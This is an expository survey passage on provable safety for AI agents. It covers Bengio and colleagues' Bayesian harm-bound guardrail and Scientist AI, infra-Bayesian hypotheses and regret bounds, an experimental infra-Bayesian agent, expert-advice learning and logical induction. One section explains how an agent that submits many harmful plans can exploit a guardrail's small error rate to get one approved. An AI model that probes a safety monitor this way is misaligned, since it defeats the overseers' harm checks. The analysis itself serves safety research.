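Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a cautious estimate of the risk that an agent's proposed action will cause harm. A separate Bayesian system considers many theories of the world, and a safety check rejects the action if the estimated risk is too high. Averaging the theories' predictions could understate the risk, because the true theory might be more pessimistic than the rest. Bengio and colleagues instead select the theory with the highest value of

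current weight × probability of harm

and use that theory's probability of harm as the bound.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and harm probabilities of 2%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying each weight by its harm probability gives 0.012, 0.15 and 0.09. The second product is the largest, so the bound is the second theory's harm probability, 50%. This bound is very cautious if the first theory is true, but too low if the third is true.

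The bound is guaranteed to hold once the true theory has the largest weight. The selected theory's weight times its probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's, and its weight is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true theory's. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the true theory has a positive prior weight, the true theory eventually gains the largest weight and keeps it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to tell when this has happened.

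An agent's data usually depend on its earlier actions, and the true theory may then never permanently gain the largest weight. Bengio and colleagues treat this case separately. Even in this case, the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If it starts at 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the weighted average probability of harm across all theories never falls below 0.0001 times the true probability. When the average is one in a million, this bound limits the true probability to 1%. But if the system's estimate of one in a million is too low by ten in a million, the true probability could be as high as 11%.

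If the class omits the true theory, even exact computation may not help, because the system may settle on a theory that underestimates the probability of harm. For example, if harm occurred whenever the earlier coin landed heads, a system that considered only heads rates of 0.5 and 0.9 would settle on a bound of 50%, although the true rate is 70%.

The theorem also assumes that no two theories make the same predictions about the data. If two theories disagreed only about a kind of harm that the data never record, no amount of evidence could show which was right.

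*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of this kind, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of any statement. The system would have no goals of its own. As a guardrail for other AI systems, it would block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a chosen threshold.

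In their design, each question has a single correct probability, given the system's theories and data. They acknowledge that a trained network would only approximate this probability, but expect more computing power to reliably improve the approximation. They also suggest estimating how large the remaining errors could be. Even so, an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve tends to find plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and these errors are independent. An agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

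Bengio and colleagues recognize that an agent might try to get around the guardrail. They would require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks and would add defenses that operate while the system runs. But a more capable guardrail can still underestimate some risks.

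## Can guarantees be proved without assuming the truth is in the class?

Researchers have proved guarantees for agents that have no complete and correct model of the world, but each approach gives weaker guarantees than realizability allows. One approach is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a theory for cases where we can't assume that the environment is in the agent's hypothesis class.

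### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary hypothesis gives every possible percept a definite probability, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. This fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. At each step, the outcome may follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. It values each action at the lowest expected reward that any of them gives, and takes the action with the highest value. The pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but each of its hypotheses is a complete environment.

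Kosoy (2024) illustrates the idea in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* with a well-known betting puzzle. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People usually pay more for a $100 bet on either color from the first urn than for the same bet on the second. No single probability of red explains this, because it would make the two bets on the second urn worth $100 in total. But an agent that assumes only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 values each of those bets at $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

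Now suppose a world produces a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model. Before each bit, the agent can pay 0.8 for a bet that returns 1 if the bit is 1. The agent's hypothesis is that even-numbered bits are 1 and odd-numbered bits can be anything. In the worst case, the bet is worth 0.2 at even steps and −0.8 at odd steps, so the agent bets only at even steps. It earns an average of 0.1 per bit, whatever the odd bits are.

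A Bayesian has to predict the odd-numbered bits too, and this can distort its beliefs about the even ones. Suppose it considers two hypotheses. Under A, even bits are always 1 and odd bits are fair coin flips. Under B, even bits are 1 with probability 0.7 and odd bits with probability 0.9. If the odd bits happen to be 1 for a while, each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under A and 0.63 under B. After 50 such pairs, the odds have shifted towards B by a factor of about 100,000. The agent then values the bet at even steps at −0.1 and declines it, although it would always win.

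A larger class can prevent this. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalized version of Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict the even bits in this example, no matter how the odd bits are generated. They left open what happens if the even bits are random with a fixed probability.

A set can also approximate a pattern that the agent can't represent exactly. Suppose a bit is 0 if its position is divisible by a square number greater than 1, such as 4, 9 or 25, and is 1 otherwise. No model with finitely many states generates this sequence. But "0 at positions divisible by 4 or 9, and anything elsewhere" is a true hypothesis that needs only a counter from 1 to 36. About 39% of all bits in the sequence are 0, and this hypothesis fixes most of those, a third of all bits.

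### Why branches not taken still matter

Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one. Suppose a ball is either red or black, and the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to the colors. Someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent gets 1 if the ball is red. On heads, it chooses between a guaranteed 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the ball is black.

Before the toss, planning to bet on black is worth 0.5 whatever the ball's color. Planning to take the 0.4 is worth 0.7 if the ball is red but only 0.2 if it is black, so the agent plans to bet. If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each distribution on that result, the bet is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 0.4.

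The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping a record of the value in the branch that didn't happen. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain, each member of the set becomes a distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a reward function f at

λ × E[f under μ] + b

After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ that agrees with it, and adds the expected reward from the excluded part to b. In the example, heads leaves an offset of 0.5 for the red ball and 0 for the black one. The bet is then worth 0.5 in both cases, while the certain 0.4 is worth 0.7 or 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan. (A final rescaling doesn't change this ranking.)

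If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every action, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With several members, the updated beliefs depend on the agent's rewards as well as the evidence, so two agents with different goals can draw different conclusions from the same data.

### What a true hypothesis guarantees

The agent starts with a class of these hypotheses and has to learn which to rely on. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls a hypothesis true if the world's behavior always stays within its sets, so several can be true at once. The paper measures regret against the reward the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known a true hypothesis but not which of the behaviors allowed by that hypothesis would occur.

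If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least this guaranteed value. When several hypotheses are true, the highest of their guaranteed values applies. For example, if "every bit is 1" is also in the class and true, the guarantee rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per bit.

The truth must therefore still lie within one of the hypotheses, but the agent no longer needs a complete description of it. A designer can always meet this condition by including the hypothesis that anything can happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The guarantee is useful only if a more informative hypothesis is also true.

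### Regret bounds since 2024

Most of the new bounds concern bandit problems, in which an agent faces the same set of choices in every round. Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is fixed but unknown, and drivers split them between the two unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. Regret is measured against the light timings that work best when drivers behave in the worst way the true hypothesis allows. Over T days, her algorithm's regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors.

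Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to multi-step tasks by treating a policy for a whole episode as a single choice. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, while the earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). For ten states, five actions and a million ten-step episodes, the new bound is about a fifth of the old one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and their setting rules out permanent traps because each episode starts afresh.

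In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case in which learning is also fast to compute. Actions and outcomes are points in balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating an action to its average outcome. The learner chooses an action by its worst-case reward, but discounts bad outcomes that differ greatly from those it has seen. It repeats that action and tracks the average outcome. When the average is surprising enough, the learner revises its beliefs about what can happen and chooses again.

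The learner makes only about log T such revisions, and its regret is again about √T. It doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis, because it can ignore possibilities that never occur. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order T^(2/3), and they credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with the improvement.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning it has no fast algorithm unless a widely held conjecture is false. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis then can't efficiently find the best action in general. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where planning is easy but learning is hard.

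### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026. It handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four tests with two slot machines.

In another test, the machines' payout probabilities could change at every step, within 0.3–0.7 for the first machine and 0.4–0.8 for the second. The agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Some of these agents chose the first machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

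They also tested Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1. A second, closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what the boxes already contain. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box pays an average of 10α dollars, and taking both pays an average of 11 − 10α. With 90% accuracy, the averages are $9 and $2. Taking only the closed box pays more on average when α is above 0.55, and the agent chose the option with the higher average on both sides of this threshold.

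We can conclude little about learning or caution from this result, because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the agent's policy affected the prediction. Only the predictor's occasional errors remained uncertain. An ordinary agent that compared the expected rewards of whole policies in the same model would have done equally well.

The most informative test had two machines, one that paid out 30% of the time and one that paid out 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the better-paying machine also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of 99% or 1%. The table shows results for agents that always chose the machine that looked best.

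| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling with the wrong prior did almost as badly, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. But every agent's class contained the true world, so this experiment tests a bad prior rather than a class that omits the truth. It also shows that caution reduces reward in a safe world. There, each choice of the worse machine adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 wrong choices. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

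### Objections and replies

Critics accept that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical theory, but they consider its general guarantees weak. In the bit example, suppose the agent also receives 0.3 per bit from a source that, under its hypothesis, might pay nothing. The agent could stop betting on the even bits and still earn more than its guaranteed 0.1. A regret bound therefore doesn't ensure that the agent uses what it has learned when rewards exceed the worst case its hypotheses allow. The critics give the example of an agent that knows a hot stove burns but might touch it again after enough unexplained good luck.

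One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm done by everything else in the world. But it is hard to choose the period for the average. A world that alternates between ever longer good and bad stretches, like the doubling blocks of heads and tails, eventually violates any limit over a fixed period. If the limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, the agent may have to spend much of that lifetime testing it.

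Defenders reply that natural algorithms wouldn't waste their luck in this way, because they follow the best policy for some hypothesis that still fits the data and touch the stove only if that policy includes doing so. They add that an agent with a rich class must keep exploring, since it can't be certain that touching the stove never helps. These replies don't strengthen the guarantee itself. A stricter standard would require the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when the true hypothesis is slightly wrong. But two true hypotheses can have different optimal policies, so no agent can always meet that standard for both.

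The results in safe worlds support another objection, that planning for the worst case can make an agent timid. A designer can make it bolder by narrowing the sets, but narrower sets are more likely to exclude the truth.

Kosoy and Pathak state that the class must still contain a true hypothesis. Nobody has yet described a class that is both informative enough for the real world and simple enough to compute with. Defenders expect that such a class exists, partly because simple methods such as deep learning work well in many domains.

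### Competing with experts

Prediction with expert advice avoids assumptions about the data altogether. Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk developed this approach around 1990. A learner hears forecasts from N experts in each round and gives more weight to those with smaller past losses. If each loss is between 0 and 1, a suitable weighting keeps the learner's total loss over T rounds within

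√(T × ln N / 2)

of the best expert's loss, on any sequence whatsoever. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the difference is at most about 186, or 0.019 per round. The weighting resembles Bayes' rule with a lowered learning rate, but the proof doesn't treat any expert as true. The learner gives up any promise of accuracy in return, because its predictions may be poor if every expert's are.

A more serious problem arises when the world reacts to the learner's actions, because the bound compares experts on the sequence that actually occurred. Suppose an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Whatever tit-for-tat does in a given round, defecting earns the agent at least 0.2 more in that round than cooperating. An agent with low regret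 against the "always defect" expert must therefore defect in almost every round, and it earns about 0.2 per round, while constant cooperation would have earned 0.6.

As a remedy, Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo proposed in 2003 to follow each expert for longer and longer stretches and judge it by the reward earned during them. This works against tit-for-tat, which cooperates again as soon as the agent does, but not against an opponent that answers a single defection by defecting forever, because one early defection then lowers the reward available in every later stretch.

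Learning is also slower when the agent sees only the result of its own action. Kosoy and Pathak note that regret can then grow with the square root of the number of policies. With 1,000 unrelated policies and 10,000 rounds, regret is about 3,200, compared with 186 when the agent sees how every policy did. For tasks with several steps, Appel and Kosoy cite a case where regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. The infra-Bayesian approach avoids this result by measuring regret against a guaranteed value instead.

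### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader using an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices.

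Suppose the statements are about distant digits of π, a tenth of which are 7, and no efficient method can predict which ones. If the market kept pricing "this digit is 7" at 0.05, a trader who bought every share would gain 0.05 per share on average, and the total gain would grow without limit. The prices must therefore approach 0.1. No trader needs a complete or correct model of mathematics. If a program produces the bits in the earlier example, a trader can bet on only the even-numbered ones, so their prices must approach 1 even if no efficient method can predict the odd ones. Appel and Kosoy's estimation algorithm also imitates a prediction market.

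Logical induction offers no useful rate of convergence. The algorithm works through an endless list of traders and gives later ones smaller budgets, so a trader that could correct a mistake may take a very long time to influence the price. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

Its guarantees also concern beliefs rather than actions. Traders can profit from correcting a price only if the truth of the statement is eventually revealed. An agent that avoids an action because the market predicts a bad result can therefore stay wrong about that action forever, just as a Bayesian agent can.
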